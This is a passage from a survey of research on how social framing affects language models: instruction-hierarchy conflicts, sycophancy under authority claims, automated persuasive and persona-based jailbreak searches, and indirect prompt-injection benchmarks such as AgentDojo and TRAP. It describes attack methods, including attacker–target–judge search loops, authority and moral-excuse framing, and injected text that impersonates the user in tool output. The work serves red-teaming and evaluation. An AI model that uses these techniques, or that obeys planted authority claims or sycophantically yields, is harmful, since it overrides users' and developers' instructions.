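The experiments above measure whether framing overcomes a refusal. A different design gives the model two harmless instructions that it can't both follow, and records which one it follows. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory constraints, on language, capital letters, length in words, number of sentences, use of keywords and frequency of a word. For example, the model might have to write a blog post about Japan in at least ten sentences and also in fewer than five. A program can check which constraint the response meets. Each constraint in a pair took a turn as the one the model should follow, which gave 1,200 test cases. The researchers also wrote a longer, more natural version of each case.

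In the system/user condition, the system message contained the constraint that should take priority, and the user message contained the task and a conflicting constraint. The six models tested, all released in 2024, followed a single constraint between 75% and 91% of the time when there was no conflict. When the constraints conflicted, obedience to the system message averaged 9.6% for Qwen2.5 7B, 10.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, 16.4% for Llama 3.1 70B, 29.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 40.8% for GPT-4o and 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. Adding to the system message that the model must always follow the constraint helped some models, but the best result was only 63.8%, for GPT-4o on the short prompts. Responses seldom mentioned the contradiction, with rates from 0.1% to 20.3%.

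For the social conditions, Geng and colleagues put both constraints in one user message and attributed them to sources of different standing. In the authority condition a CEO requires one and an intern the other. The expertise condition sets an article in *Nature* against a personal blog, and the consensus condition sets 90% of surveyed experts against a minority. Three of the six models took these tests. The measure is priority adherence,

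PAR = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂),

where R₁ is the share of responses that satisfy only the favoured constraint and R₂ the share that satisfy only the other one. Responses that satisfy neither drop out.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
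| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every social score is higher than the system/user score for the same model. Geng and colleagues infer that models learn social hierarchies from their original training text, and that these hierarchies influence behaviour more than the formal roles developers add later. The scores only partly support this, because a model unaffected by status would not score zero.

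The researchers swapped the sources between the constraints and also varied the order. Consider a model that always writes in English, whoever asks. It obeys the CEO whenever the CEO wants English and disobeys whenever the CEO wants French, so it scores 50%. More generally, let a be the probability that a model follows a given constraint when the high-status source supports it, and b the probability when the low-status source does. If both arrangements contribute equally many responses, then

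PAR = ½ + (a − b)/2.

The effect of the label, a − b, is twice the distance from 50%. The CEO label has an effect of 40 points for GPT-4o mini, 8 for Qwen and −35 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which followed the intern more often than the CEO and also favoured the blog over *Nature*. Only the consensus condition produced a sizeable positive effect in all three models, from 24 to 56 points.

The system/user scores need a different reading because the favoured constraint always came first, in the system message, and the other always came last, next to the task. Qwen's score of 14.4% means that it followed the user's constraint in about 86% of the conflicts it resolved. This shows a strong preference for the user message, or for the most recent instruction. Putting both constraints in a single message removes that preference, so the rise from 14.4% to 54.0% requires hardly any deference to a CEO. Geng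 and colleagues report that order made little difference in the social conditions, but they varied the order only within one message.

No condition tested a social cue against a formal role. A direct test would put one constraint in the system message and the opposing one in the user message, attributed to a CEO, then compare the result with that of the same prompt without the attribution. Two later studies that build on these data, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) and *Who is In Charge?*, examine steering a model through its internals. The 2026 study also puts its social cues together in one user message.

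It is also doubtful that favouring the CEO is an error. A user who passes on conflicting wishes from a CEO and an intern probably wants the CEO's to prevail, and the instruction hierarchy doesn't rank people mentioned within a single user message. Safety training doesn't cover the number of sentences in a blog post, so the model has no reason to refuse. An attacker needs the model to break a rule, but following the CEO's wish in this experiment doesn't break any.

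### Rank or plain instruction

A sentence about rank may trigger a habit of deference learned from human writing, or it may tell the model which instruction to prefer, as any clear rule would. The first version of the paper by Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such a rule and had no social conditions. When the researchers numbered the constraints and stated which should win, the six models obeyed 37% to 81% of the time, compared with 7% to 47% on the same short prompts with only the system/user separation. GPT-4o mini reached 81% without any mention of a CEO or an expert, so a plain rule can be as effective as the social cues.

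*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast between models working in pairs. Telling a model about its partner's credentials, such as a doctorate and 18 years of experience, produced an asymmetry of 6% (p = .23), which chance could explain. Telling a model that it was the junior and that its senior partner's judgment took precedence produced an asymmetry of 35% (p < .001). The figures come from a pilot and a later full experiment, so other differences between the two may have contributed. The results fit the view that models respond more to being told whom to follow than to signs of status. If that is right, "I am the administrator" should have less effect than "the administrator's instructions take priority over the user's". A study that puts both sentences in one prompt can't separate their effects.

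The type of authority may also matter. In *Belief in Authority* (2026), which examined models that evaluated material together in conversation, holders of an office such as judge, foreman or manager had less influence than experts or admired figures. In *Control Illusion*, the CEO likewise scored slightly below the *Nature* article in all three models. But much of the effect in *Belief in Authority* seems to come from the model that plays the authority, which changes its position less often. This is an effect of the persona on the model assigned to it and does not require the other models to defer.

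### Agreement against the evidence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user against the evidence. Measuring it requires a control for the evidence as well as for the pressure, because a model that never changes its answer might be resisting the user or ignoring everything it has read. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, vary the two separately. For each question Q they write two passages of evidence, C and C′, that support opposite answers. They then add an authority claim P at one of three strengths, or none. A model is pressure-independent if its answers have the same probabilities with and without the claim,

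π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | ∅, C, Q),

and evidence-responsive if swapping C for C′ changes them. Their 800 question groups cover mathematics, physics, political science and matters of opinion.

A classifier that detects contradictions between texts scored how much the models' answers changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before the models had any special training, moving from weak to strong pressure changed answers to factual questions by 0.01 to 0.05 in six of the seven models and by 0.11 in Llama 3. On opinion questions, the change ranged from 0.03 to 0.08. Reversing the evidence changed answers by 0.29 to 0.45 on factual questions and by 0.19 to 0.29 on opinion questions. In these small and mid-sized open models, a stronger claim of expertise had a measurable effect on the answer, but a far smaller one than contrary evidence.

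The drift score compares weak with strong pressure, so it misses any change that weak pressure had already caused. Weak pressure may have caused some change, because without pressure the paired answers contradicted each other with an average score of 0.96, more than twice the separation under pressure. This comparison is imperfect, since Mohsin and colleagues kept only question groups whose unpressured answers disagreed. Still, an authority claim may reduce a model's use of evidence more than the small drift scores suggest.

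Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, drifted least on factual questions. On opinion questions they scored highest on generic agreement, a measure that combines hedging with support for the user's stated view. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.21 and Qwen3 scored 0.18, against 0.07 to 0.10 for the Gemma, Mistral and Llama models. All three strengths of pressure in the training data are claims of authority, so the results distinguish the effect of authority from that of evidence, but they don't show how authority compares with urgency, flattery or repeated objections.

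Strict pressure independence is also a debatable ideal. Mohsin and colleagues treat a doctor's pharmacological reasoning as evidence but "as a doctor, you should agree with me" as pressure. Yet people reasonably give some weight to a doctor's opinion without hearing the reasons. How much an unverified claim should change a model's answer depends on how often such claims are true.

A sycophantic answer can be wrong without being a security failure. Suppose a calendar lists a meeting on Tuesday, a user who claims to run the office insists that it is on Wednesday, and the assistant agrees. The user has a false answer, but nobody has overridden a developer's rule or obtained anything forbidden. If a stranger's email makes the same claim and the assistant then sends the stranger the meeting notes, an attacker has obtained something against the user's wishes. The two failures may share a cause,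 since in both the assistant trusts an unsupported claim over better information. But a study that scores only answers doesn't measure how often the assistant would send the notes. The assistant may also send them because the email tells it to, without believing anything the email says.

### From a measured effect to an attack

When two prompts differ only in framing and the researcher runs both many times, a difference in compliance is a causal effect of the wording. *Call Me A Jerk* establishes such an effect for its authority prompts on GPT-4o mini, and the 2026 experiment does so for several principles on three newer models. Either result might not hold for a different model or a reworded prompt. Meincke and colleagues warn that effect sizes varied greatly with how they worded each principle.

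An attacker cares more about total success than about Δ. In the insult experiment, the control prompt, which named Jim Smith, succeeded 31.9% of the time. Sending it in three independent conversations would produce at least one insult with probability 1 − 0.681³, or about 68%, close to the 72% from a single attempt naming Andrew Ng. Framing of this strength mainly reduces the number of attempts needed. It matters more where the control almost never works, as with the authority prompts for the drug request, or where a service blocks accounts after a few refusals.

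Commercial products usually have protections that these experiments leave out. A developer's system prompt may narrow the topic, a filter may inspect the response, and the application may require a login or human approval before it acts. But an attacker can revise a prompt after each refusal, while these researchers fixed their wording in advance. The measured rates are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on an attack's success rate. The judge in *Call Me A Jerk* also assessed only whether the response supplied what the user requested, not whether drug instructions would work.

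Apart from the system/user condition in *Control Illusion*, the comparisons of framing on real requests all put the social cue in the user's message, where the model is supposed to find instructions. The model isn't supposed to follow instructions in a stranger's email, so an authority claim that persuades it when a user types it could fail there.

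## Automated searches for persuasive and persona-based jailbreaks

In an automated search, a program keeps changing the wording of a prompt until the target model complies. Controlled experiments instead fix the wording in advance and measure how much one social cue increases compliance. Security researchers use automated searches for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does.

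### The common loop

Most searches use three language models. An attacker model rewrites a forbidden request, the target model answers it, and a judge model scores the answer. The program sends the rewrites that led to the highest-scoring answers back to the attacker model, along with those answers, and the attacker model uses them to write new versions. The loop stops when an answer reaches a set score or the program reaches its limit on attempts. The search only needs to exchange messages with the target model, so it works without access to the model's weights.

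Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a 2024 method that newer studies often use as a baseline, follows this pattern. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) ran TAP for up to ten rounds, keeping at most ten prompts per round and writing three new versions of each. Starting from one prompt, that allows at most 3 + 9 + 27 + (7 × 30) = 249 attempts at a single request. The success rate counts a request as broken if any of these attempts works.

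Researchers add social framing through the attacker's instructions, which may include a list of persuasion techniques, a character to write as, or a story to maintain over several messages.

### From shared prompts to automated ones

People spread the first persona jailbreaks by copying them from one another. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that appeared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The five most effective had a success rate of 0.95 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

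In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023), Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues automated the writing of persona prompts. They had a language model choose a persona likely to comply with a given harmful request, then write the prompt that assigned it. The rate of harmful responses from GPT-4 rose from 0.23% to 42.5%, and the prompts also worked on Claude 2 (61.0%) and Vicuna (35.9%). *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) automated persuasion by rewriting requests with its forty techniques. Its reported success rate was above 92% on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with up to ten tries per request.

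These results are now historical, since all the target models are obsolete. Hand-written jailbreaks have also become less effective. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) tested a set of them on GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, where they worked for only 8% of requests. Crescendo, a scripted attack that escalates over several turns, worked for 56%, and the researchers' own automated search worked for 90%.

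*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a genetic algorithm to combine and alter persona descriptions, keeping the ones that produced fewer refusals. The evolved personas cut refusal rates by 50–70% on several models, and adding them to other attacks raised success by 10–20%. A lower refusal rate is weaker evidence that an attack works than a higher success rate, because a model can stop refusing and still give a useless answer.

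### The searches of 2026

*Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Wang and Wang, April 2026) describes an attack on the steps that a reasoning model shows before its answer. The attacker tries to get harmful material into those steps without changing the final answer to a user's harmless question. A helper model picks risky topics that fit the question and names an institution with authority over them. The prompt then attributes the task to that institution and supplies a moral excuse for the content.

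In May, Morasso and colleagues extended TAP with personas, such as a student or a doctor, and with cards describing twelve strategies that range from role-play to misspelling. The personas give the prompt's supposed author a background and a style, so they are closer to authority claims than to personas assigned to the target. However, the role-play card can also lead the attacker to assign the target an identity.

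Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, also in May, evolved entire simulated dialogues. The target model receives each dialogue in one call, as if the conversation had already taken place. This combines role-play with imitated turns, which comes close to structural spoofing.

In August 2026, Feng, Wu and colleagues trained a small attacker model with reinforcement learning (*PsychJail*). Before each message, the attacker writes a private analysis of the target's last reply and names one of the forty techniques from the 2024 study. Its reward for success is the largest value of sₜ/t, where sₜ is the judge's score at turn t, so the reward is higher when it jailbreaks the target in fewer turns.

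Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed in September with *Before the Script, Set the Stage*, which describes a search over eighteen influence factors, including authority, urgency and reciprocity. Each factor is on or off at each of four turns, which gives 2⁷² possible combinations. A separate "worldview simulation" module keeps the requester's identity, setting and reasons consistent across turns.

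| Study | Targets | Allowed per request | Judge and threshold | Success | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | DeepSeek R1, Qwen2.5-Max, o4-mini | 3 tries | GPT-4o, harm above 1 out of 5 | 83.6% | 20.5% |
| Morasso and colleagues | GPT-OSS 120B | 6 parallel searches of up to 10 rounds | GPT-OSS 120B, 10 out of 10 | 97.3% | 57.7% (TAP) |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | Four open models, 8B to 120B | A fixed query budget | Two-stage judge, at least 4 out of 5 | 90–100% | 56% on GPT-OSS 120B (Crescendo) |
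| Feng and colleagues | Four open models, 7B to 9B | 5 turns | HarmBench classifier, above 0.9 | 87.3% | 86.2% (TROJail) |
| Chen and colleagues | Six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 conversations of up to 4 turns | DeepSeek-V3.2, 5 out of 5 | 79.2% | 51.4% (CL-GSO) |

The success rates can't be ranked against each other because Wang and Wang count any harm above the lowest score, while Chen and colleagues require the target to fulfil the request completely. The averages also combine very different results across targets. The worldview search succeeded on every request with Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on 75.0% with GLM-4.7, 58.8% with GPT-5.1 and 42.5% with GPT-OSS 120B. A baseline that disguises requests as code completion, without any social framing, did better on GPT-OSS 120B, at 52.5%.

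### How much the framing contributes

When a search finds a prompt that gets past a model's safety training, the persuasion in the prompt may not be the cause, because the search also rephrased the request, made it more specific and tried many versions. Researchers can help separate these causes with an ablation, in which they remove one component and run the attack again.

PsychJail's main comparison suggests that a list of persuasion techniques adds little. TROJail, the best of the ten baselines, also trains an attacker on whole conversations, but without such a list. Its average was only about one point lower than PsychJail's, and it beat PsychJail in four of the twelve combinations of target and test set. However, TROJail's attacker also writes ordinary prose, and it may have learned to persuade without being given the techniques' names.

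Feng and colleagues ran four ablations, but none removed the techniques. Success fell most, from 93.0% to 66.5%, when they skipped the initial training that taught the attacker its output format. It fell to 87.7% when they dropped the rule that every turn must contain an analysis of the target's reaction, which they present as evidence for their theory of persuasion. But the rule only checks that the required sections are there in the right order, not whether the analysis is correct.

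The techniques that worked best are also ones most people wouldn't call pressure. Storytelling broke Qwen2.5 7B on 63% of the turns where the attacker used it, Gemma 2 9B on 47% and Llama 3.1 8B on 38%. Logical appeals broke Llama on 53% of the turns that used them, compared with 2% for appeals to shared values. Feng and colleagues caution that the attacker chose when to use each technique, so harder requests may have received different ones. The attacker never tried thirteen of the forty techniques, including reciprocity and scarcity of supply, so the study doesn't measure how well those work.

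When Wang and Wang removed the authority framing, average success against o4-mini on three sets of questions fell from 79% to 54%. Removing only the moral excuse lowered it to 65%, and removing both lowered it to 40%. This is the clearest sign in these searches that an appeal to authority helps, but the experiment had no control text of similar length that named a source without authority. The deleted authority passage also gave the task an evaluative purpose, so losing that pretext may explain part of the drop. Against Qwen2.5-Max, the attack still succeeded 65% of the time without either framing.

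Wang and Wang suggest that o4-mini responds strongly to authority because OpenAI trained it to follow an instruction hierarchy. But an institution named in a user's message has no rank of its own in that hierarchy. If their explanation is right, the model has learned to defer to claims of rank that it should disregard under the hierarchy.

In Morasso and colleagues' experiments, strategy cards raised the attack success rate more than personas did. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, the cards alone raised it by 34.7 points, and the full method raised it by 39.6. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (Morasso, Halimi and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives 37.0 for the full method. Personas therefore added only 2 to 5 points once the attacker had the cards. They mainly increased the number of different working prompts, partly because six parallel searches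 have more chances to find one than a single search does. The cards' effect can't be attributed to social framing alone, because they also include encoding, misspelling and splitting a request into parts.

The full method also used more queries, but a variant that discards near-duplicate prompts allows a fairer comparison.

| Attacker model | TAP: success (queries per request) | Personas and cards, duplicates removed: success (queries per request) |
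|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% (56) | 94.6% (62) |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% (69) | 96.1% (70) |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% (37) | 87.3% (96) |

With the first two attackers, success rose sharply on almost the same number of queries, so extra queries can't explain the gain. Granite 3.3 8B used more than twice as many queries and did no better. The framing seems to help attackers that would otherwise search poorly.

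The ablations in the worldview study tested 80 requests on GLM-4.7. Removing the simulated worldview reduced the number of successful requests from 60 to 55. That difference is too small to establish an effect, especially since a separate run of the complete attack on the same model succeeded 70.0% of the time, compared with 75.0% in the main test. Removing any one part of the worldview made no significant difference, perhaps because the attacker reconstructed the missing part from the others.

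Removing either the pressure or the relational factors left 57 successful attacks, and removing the appeals to legitimacy and norms left 62. Two other groups mattered much more. Only 45 attacks succeeded without the factors that make a task clear and seem achievable, and only 46 without the single factor that promises a gain. Promising a gain is a form of social pressure, like the tip in the meeting-notes example, but a clearly defined task is just a better instruction. Chen and colleagues found that moving towards a concrete task was also the most consistent way to recover after a refusal.

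### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If every try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An attack that works 22% of the time will succeed within ten tries with probability 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* reported roughly that figure for ten tries.

Converting to single-try rates also changes how large an ablation effect looks. Wang and Wang allowed three tries, and authority framing raised success against o4-mini from 54% to 79%, a gain of 25 points. If the tries were independent, the single-try rates would be about 23% and 41%, a gain of about 18 points.

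Real tries are rarely independent, because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose an attack works on 44% of tries for half the requests and never works for the rest. Its average single-try rate is still 22%, but ten tries succeed on only about 50% of requests, because repeating the attack doesn't help with the other half. Whenever difficulty varies like this, applying the formula to the average rate overestimates success.

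PsychJail's results show that the gains from extra turns can shrink quickly. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker succeeded on 67.2% of requests by the first turn, 78.3% by the second and 79.7% by the third. If each turn had independently succeeded at the first turn's rate, the totals would have been 89.3% after two turns and 96.5% after three. Of the requests that failed on the first turn, about a third succeeded on the second, but only 7% of the rest succeeded on the third. The remaining requests were probably harder, and the conversation by then included the target's earlier refusals.

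Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An automated search uses each failure to improve later prompts, so its tenth prompt may be much better than its first. Nobody can therefore reliably calculate a ten-try success rate from a single-try rate, or the reverse, without the record of individual attempts.

Published counts of queries or turns may also leave out much of the search. Chen and colleagues report an average of 2.46 queries, but this covers only the selected conversation for each request. Their program could try up to 24 conversations per request and averaged 9.1 on GLM-4.7. PsychJail's five-turn limit excludes training, and each result in its headline average comes from an attacker trained against the model it was tested on. The attacker trained on Mistral 7B succeeded 94.6% of the time on Mistral but averaged only 57.2% on the other three models.

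### Problems with automated judges

A search that tries thousands of prompts needs an automated judge, and it can appear to succeed when the judge mistakes a harmless response for a harmful one. Suppose the judge makes this mistake on 2% of harmless responses. If 24 independent attempts all produce harmless responses, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. The search then stops and records a breach that never happened. Testing the judge on a random sample of responses would show the 2% error rate, but not how often searches end in a false success.

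The risk is greater when the same judge guides the search and grades the result. Feng and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful compliance, as both the reward and the final judge. Their attacker could therefore learn to produce responses that the classifier wrongly labels harmful. In the persona study, GPT-OSS 120B was both target and judge. One person checked a subset of its decisions, and agreement between the two was respectable, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but this leaves room for error in the 97.3% success rate.

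Chen and colleagues examined their judge more thoroughly. In their search, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the attacks, scored the responses and was one of the targets. They later had six judge models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, score 477 of the 480 final responses with only the harmful request for context. GPT-5.1 gave the top score to the smallest share of responses, 48.7%, and GPT-OSS 120B to the largest, 71.1%. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave it to 54.1%, although it had scored 79.2% of attacks as successful during the search.

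Chen and colleagues warn that these two rates aren't directly comparable, because the judge's scores during the search also determined what the program tried next. Still, a drop would be expected if the search had kept responses that happened to receive generous scores. Other findings support the judge's scores. Five human annotators reviewed 47 of the responses, and none gave the top score to a response they considered safe. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the top score to eight of these responses, and the median human score was the top score for seven. All six judges also agreed on which three targets were more vulnerable, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

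Stricter judging may exclude real breaches as well as false ones. When a top score required at least four of the six judges to agree, the panel missed three responses whose median human score was the highest possible and wrongly added one.

### Attacks that displace a persona

The searches above use personas to obtain forbidden content. *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, January 2026) describes an attack that aims to change the persona itself. For example, a developer might use the system prompt to make a tutor patient and agreeable. The attacker can't edit that prompt, but inserts a user message with questions about personality and answers that fit the opposite character. The tutor may then become curt with students without producing forbidden material.

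Despite the title, this is a direct prompt injection under the definitions used here, because it overrides the developer's instructions and needn't defeat any safety training. Sandhan and colleagues measure it by giving the model a personality questionnaire before and after the attack. Each of five traits has a score from 1 to 5, so the largest possible change is 4 points. For the set of targeted traits T, their measure is

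STIR = (100 / 4|T|) × Σ max(0, dᵢ(Pᵢ,after − Pᵢ,before)),

where Pᵢ is the score for trait i, and dᵢ is +1 if the attacker wants to raise it and −1 to lower it. If the only target is agreeableness and it falls from 5 to 2, the score is 75%. This means that the trait moved three-quarters of the maximum distance, not that three-quarters of attacks succeeded.

On one standard questionnaire, the attack scored 95.6% with DeepSeek-V3 and 89.9% with GPT-4o, while unrelated filler text scored about 1% and 0%, respectively. An adapted "Do Anything Now" prompt scored 92.5% with DeepSeek-V3 but 0% with GPT-4o. On o3-mini, several older attacks did better than the new attack.

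The ablation isolates the effect of the planted answers' content better than most of the jailbreak studies isolate the effect of persuasion. In tests on four models, questions about extraversion with consistently introverted answers produced the complete shift. Random answers to the same questions reduced the score to 10–40%, and questions about another trait reduced it to 1–10%. The models were following the pattern in the answers, and the length of the inserted text alone did not produce the shift. But a questionnaire measures only how a model describes itself. Sandhan and colleagues also observed changed behaviour in simulated tutoring, mental health and customer support, which is closer to the harm developers would worry about.

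### Which targets still matter

A prompt found on one model can work on another, so an attacker can search on a model they run themselves and send only the finished prompt to a commercial service. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took the 40 most harmful attacks they had found on GPT-OSS 120B and sent them unchanged to commercial models. Twenty-eight (70%) worked on GPT-5 and the same number on Gemini 3 Flash, but only six (15%) worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and seven (17.5%) on Claude Opus 4.7. These attacks had all worked very well on GPT-OSS 120B, so the 70% rates aren't averages over all requests. The results also don't establish how the Claude models would hold up against a search aimed at them directly.

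Many of the other targets are old or small, but they still matter because people can download GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B and run them indefinitely, and the original developer can't replace those copies with a safer version. Results for hosted models, such as o4-mini and GPT-5.1, matter only while the company offers those models, and it can change the filters around them at any time. None of these searches covered the leading models of autumn 2026, so their success rates may not apply to those models.

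## Benchmarks that plant framed instructions in an agent's data

The automated searches send their prompts as the user. An agent is a language model that can use tools such as an email client or a browser, so it also reads text written by strangers. Several benchmarks test agents against indirect injection by planting an attacker's instruction in that text.

### How a benchmark scores an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four applications: an office suite with mail, calendar and files, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as summarising the day's appointments, and 27 injection tasks, such as sending a security code to the attacker. It pairs every user task with every injection task in the same application, which makes 629 pairs in total. The office suite, for example, has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks,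 which make 240 pairs.

For each pair, a program inserts the attacker's text somewhere that an outsider could control and that the agent will read during the user's task. In the meeting-notes example, one function would check whether the agent summarized the inbox correctly, and another whether it sent the notes out. Both functions are ordinary code that inspects the state of the simulated application. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

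AgentDojo reports three rates. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs of user task and attacker goal in which the agent completes the user's task without side effects from the attack. The targeted attack success rate is the share of those pairs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

A low attack success rate can mean that the agent resisted the attack or that it wasn't capable of carrying it out. Cohere's Command R+ achieved the attacker's goal in only 1% of pairs, but it completed only 25% of the user tasks even without an attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairs in AgentDojo and describes a check that helps separate the two explanations. The benchmark also gives the agent each injection task as an ordinary user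 request, which shows whether the agent can do it at all.

Another solution is to make the attacker's goal very short. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, count an attack as successful when the agent clicks a planted button or link. They argue this click is the critical step, because the attacker controls everything the agent reads on the next page. But a TRAP success rate doesn't show how often an agent would go on to leak data after the click.

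### A message that claims to come from the user

AgentDojo's main attack, the "important message", impersonates the user. The attacker writes inside a tag that marks the text as information, addresses the model by name, claims to be the user, and signs with the user's name. The attacker asks the model to do the attacker's task first and says it can do the original task afterward. The attack therefore pressures the model only to add a step to the user's task, not to abandon it.

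Debenedetti and colleagues compared this template with three plainer ones on GPT-4o.

| Template | How it presents the attacker's task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| To-do | As an item on a to-do list | 3.7% |
| Ignore previous | As a replacement for earlier instructions | 5.4% |
| InjecAgent | As a replacement for earlier instructions, with a strong marker of importance | 5.7% |
| Important message | As a request from the user, to do first | 47.7% |

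The paper's table of this comparison gives 57.7% for the important message, which is probably a misprint. Two other tables give 47.7%, and according to the text, choosing the best of the four templates for each pair adds about 10 points to reach 57.6%.

The 42-point gap between the important message and the best plain template reflects more than impersonation, because the templates also differ in tag, length, politeness and the order of the tasks. A model might follow the important message, whoever seems to have written it, because the message doesn't conflict with the user's request.

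A second experiment changed only the names in the message.

| Names in the message | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None ("the user" writes to "the model") | 45.8% |
| Correct user | 46.1% |
| Correct model | 44.8% |
| Correct user and model | 47.7% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% |

Knowing the names hardly helps the attacker. Using both correct names raises GPT-4o's score by 1.9 points, which could be chance because the 95% confidence interval is about 4 points either way. But a wrong name halves the success rate. AgentDojo's default system prompt states the user's name, so a trusted part of GPT-4o's input contradicted the false signature.

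This could mean that GPT-4o's compliance depended on whether the writer's claimed identity was correct. But using the wrong model name lowered success just as much, even though the writer still claimed to be the user. Any mismatch may make a message look meant for someone else. Impersonating the user also can't explain the template's whole advantage, since a message signed with the wrong user's name still worked about four times as often as the plain templates. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test the same message with no claimed sender, which would have measured the effect of impersonation directly.

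Among the other models tested in 2024, the important message succeeded on 34% of pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 29% with GPT-4 Turbo, 11% with Claude 3 Opus and 8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Debenedetti and colleagues observed that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models couldn't finish the attacker's task. Claude 3 Opus was an exception, completing almost as many user tasks as GPT-4o (67% against 69%) but following the attacker about a quarter as often.

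Success also depended on the application and the position of the text. GPT-4o followed the attacker in 92% of the Slack pairs, where the attacker controls much of what the tools return. It never fully carried out one travel attack, which required it to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details. Attack text worked best at the end of a tool's output, where it succeeded up to 70% of the time. These differences are as large as the difference between templates, so two studies of the same wording can report very different rates if they place it differently.

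Researchers still use AgentDojo on newer models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers to test whether comparisons between models hold when the attack arrives through a different surface. Damianakis and Psounis describe preliminary tests in which a language model repeatedly rewrote AgentDojo's injections for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.8 27B. They give no figures, but call the share of tasks breached at least once "high" and conclude that tests with fixed injections understate an agent's exposure. Because the rewrites could use any construction, the result is evidence that current agents remain vulnerable to indirect injection, but it does not show that impersonating the user still works.

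### Persuading an agent on a web page

TRAP, by Korgul and colleagues, uses copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, with three harmless tasks for each, such as reading the details of a calendar event. An attacker can edit one field on the page, such as the event's location. The planted text combines one of seven persuasion principles (Cialdini's original six and unity) with one of five methods of manipulating a language model, which include an order to override earlier instructions, role-play and planted reasoning steps. The 35 resulting templates, each applied to all 18 tasks, give 630 tests per model. In one authority template, the text is written as an administrator's policy notice that requires the reader to accept certain terms before viewing the event.

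| Model | User tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

Across all six models, 948 of 3,780 attacks (25%) succeeded. Korgul and colleagues describe this as consistent with an average of 21.5% on AgentDojo, but that figure averages the ten models from 2024 and comes from a different template and a harder goal. GPT-5's 13% is a better guide to a strong model from 2025, although newer models have since replaced it too. Llama 4 Maverick's low rate is less reassuring because the model could seldom complete even the harmless tasks. In another 639 runs, the agent read the planted text and then reached its limit of 35 steps. Such a run leaves the user's task unfinished, but it counts as a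 successful attack only if the agent clicked.

Korgul and colleagues report how the successful attacks divide among the seven principles. Social proof accounts for 18.1% of the successes, consistency for 17.9% and unity for 10.4%. These shares aren't success rates, but the balanced design allows an approximate conversion. Each principle appears in a seventh of the runs, or 540, so the success rate for a principle with share q is about

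948q / 540.

This gives 32% for social proof, 31% for consistency and 18% for unity. The choice of principle therefore matters, but two features unrelated to social pressure mattered more. Buttons were more than three times as effective as links. Tailoring the text to the user's task, such as writing "the event details" instead of "the content", raised success by up to nearly six times.

The benchmark can compare principles with each other, but it can't show how much persuasion adds. All 35 templates contain a persuasion principle, so there is no control that keeps the same button and manipulation method but removes the social cue. The principles also rank differently here than in user messages. Unity had the second-largest effect in the 2026 experiment by Meincke and colleagues, but it has the lowest success rate in TRAP. The models and wordings differ too, so the reversal doesn't show that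 where the persuasion appears is the cause, but a ranking from one setting is a poor guide to the other.

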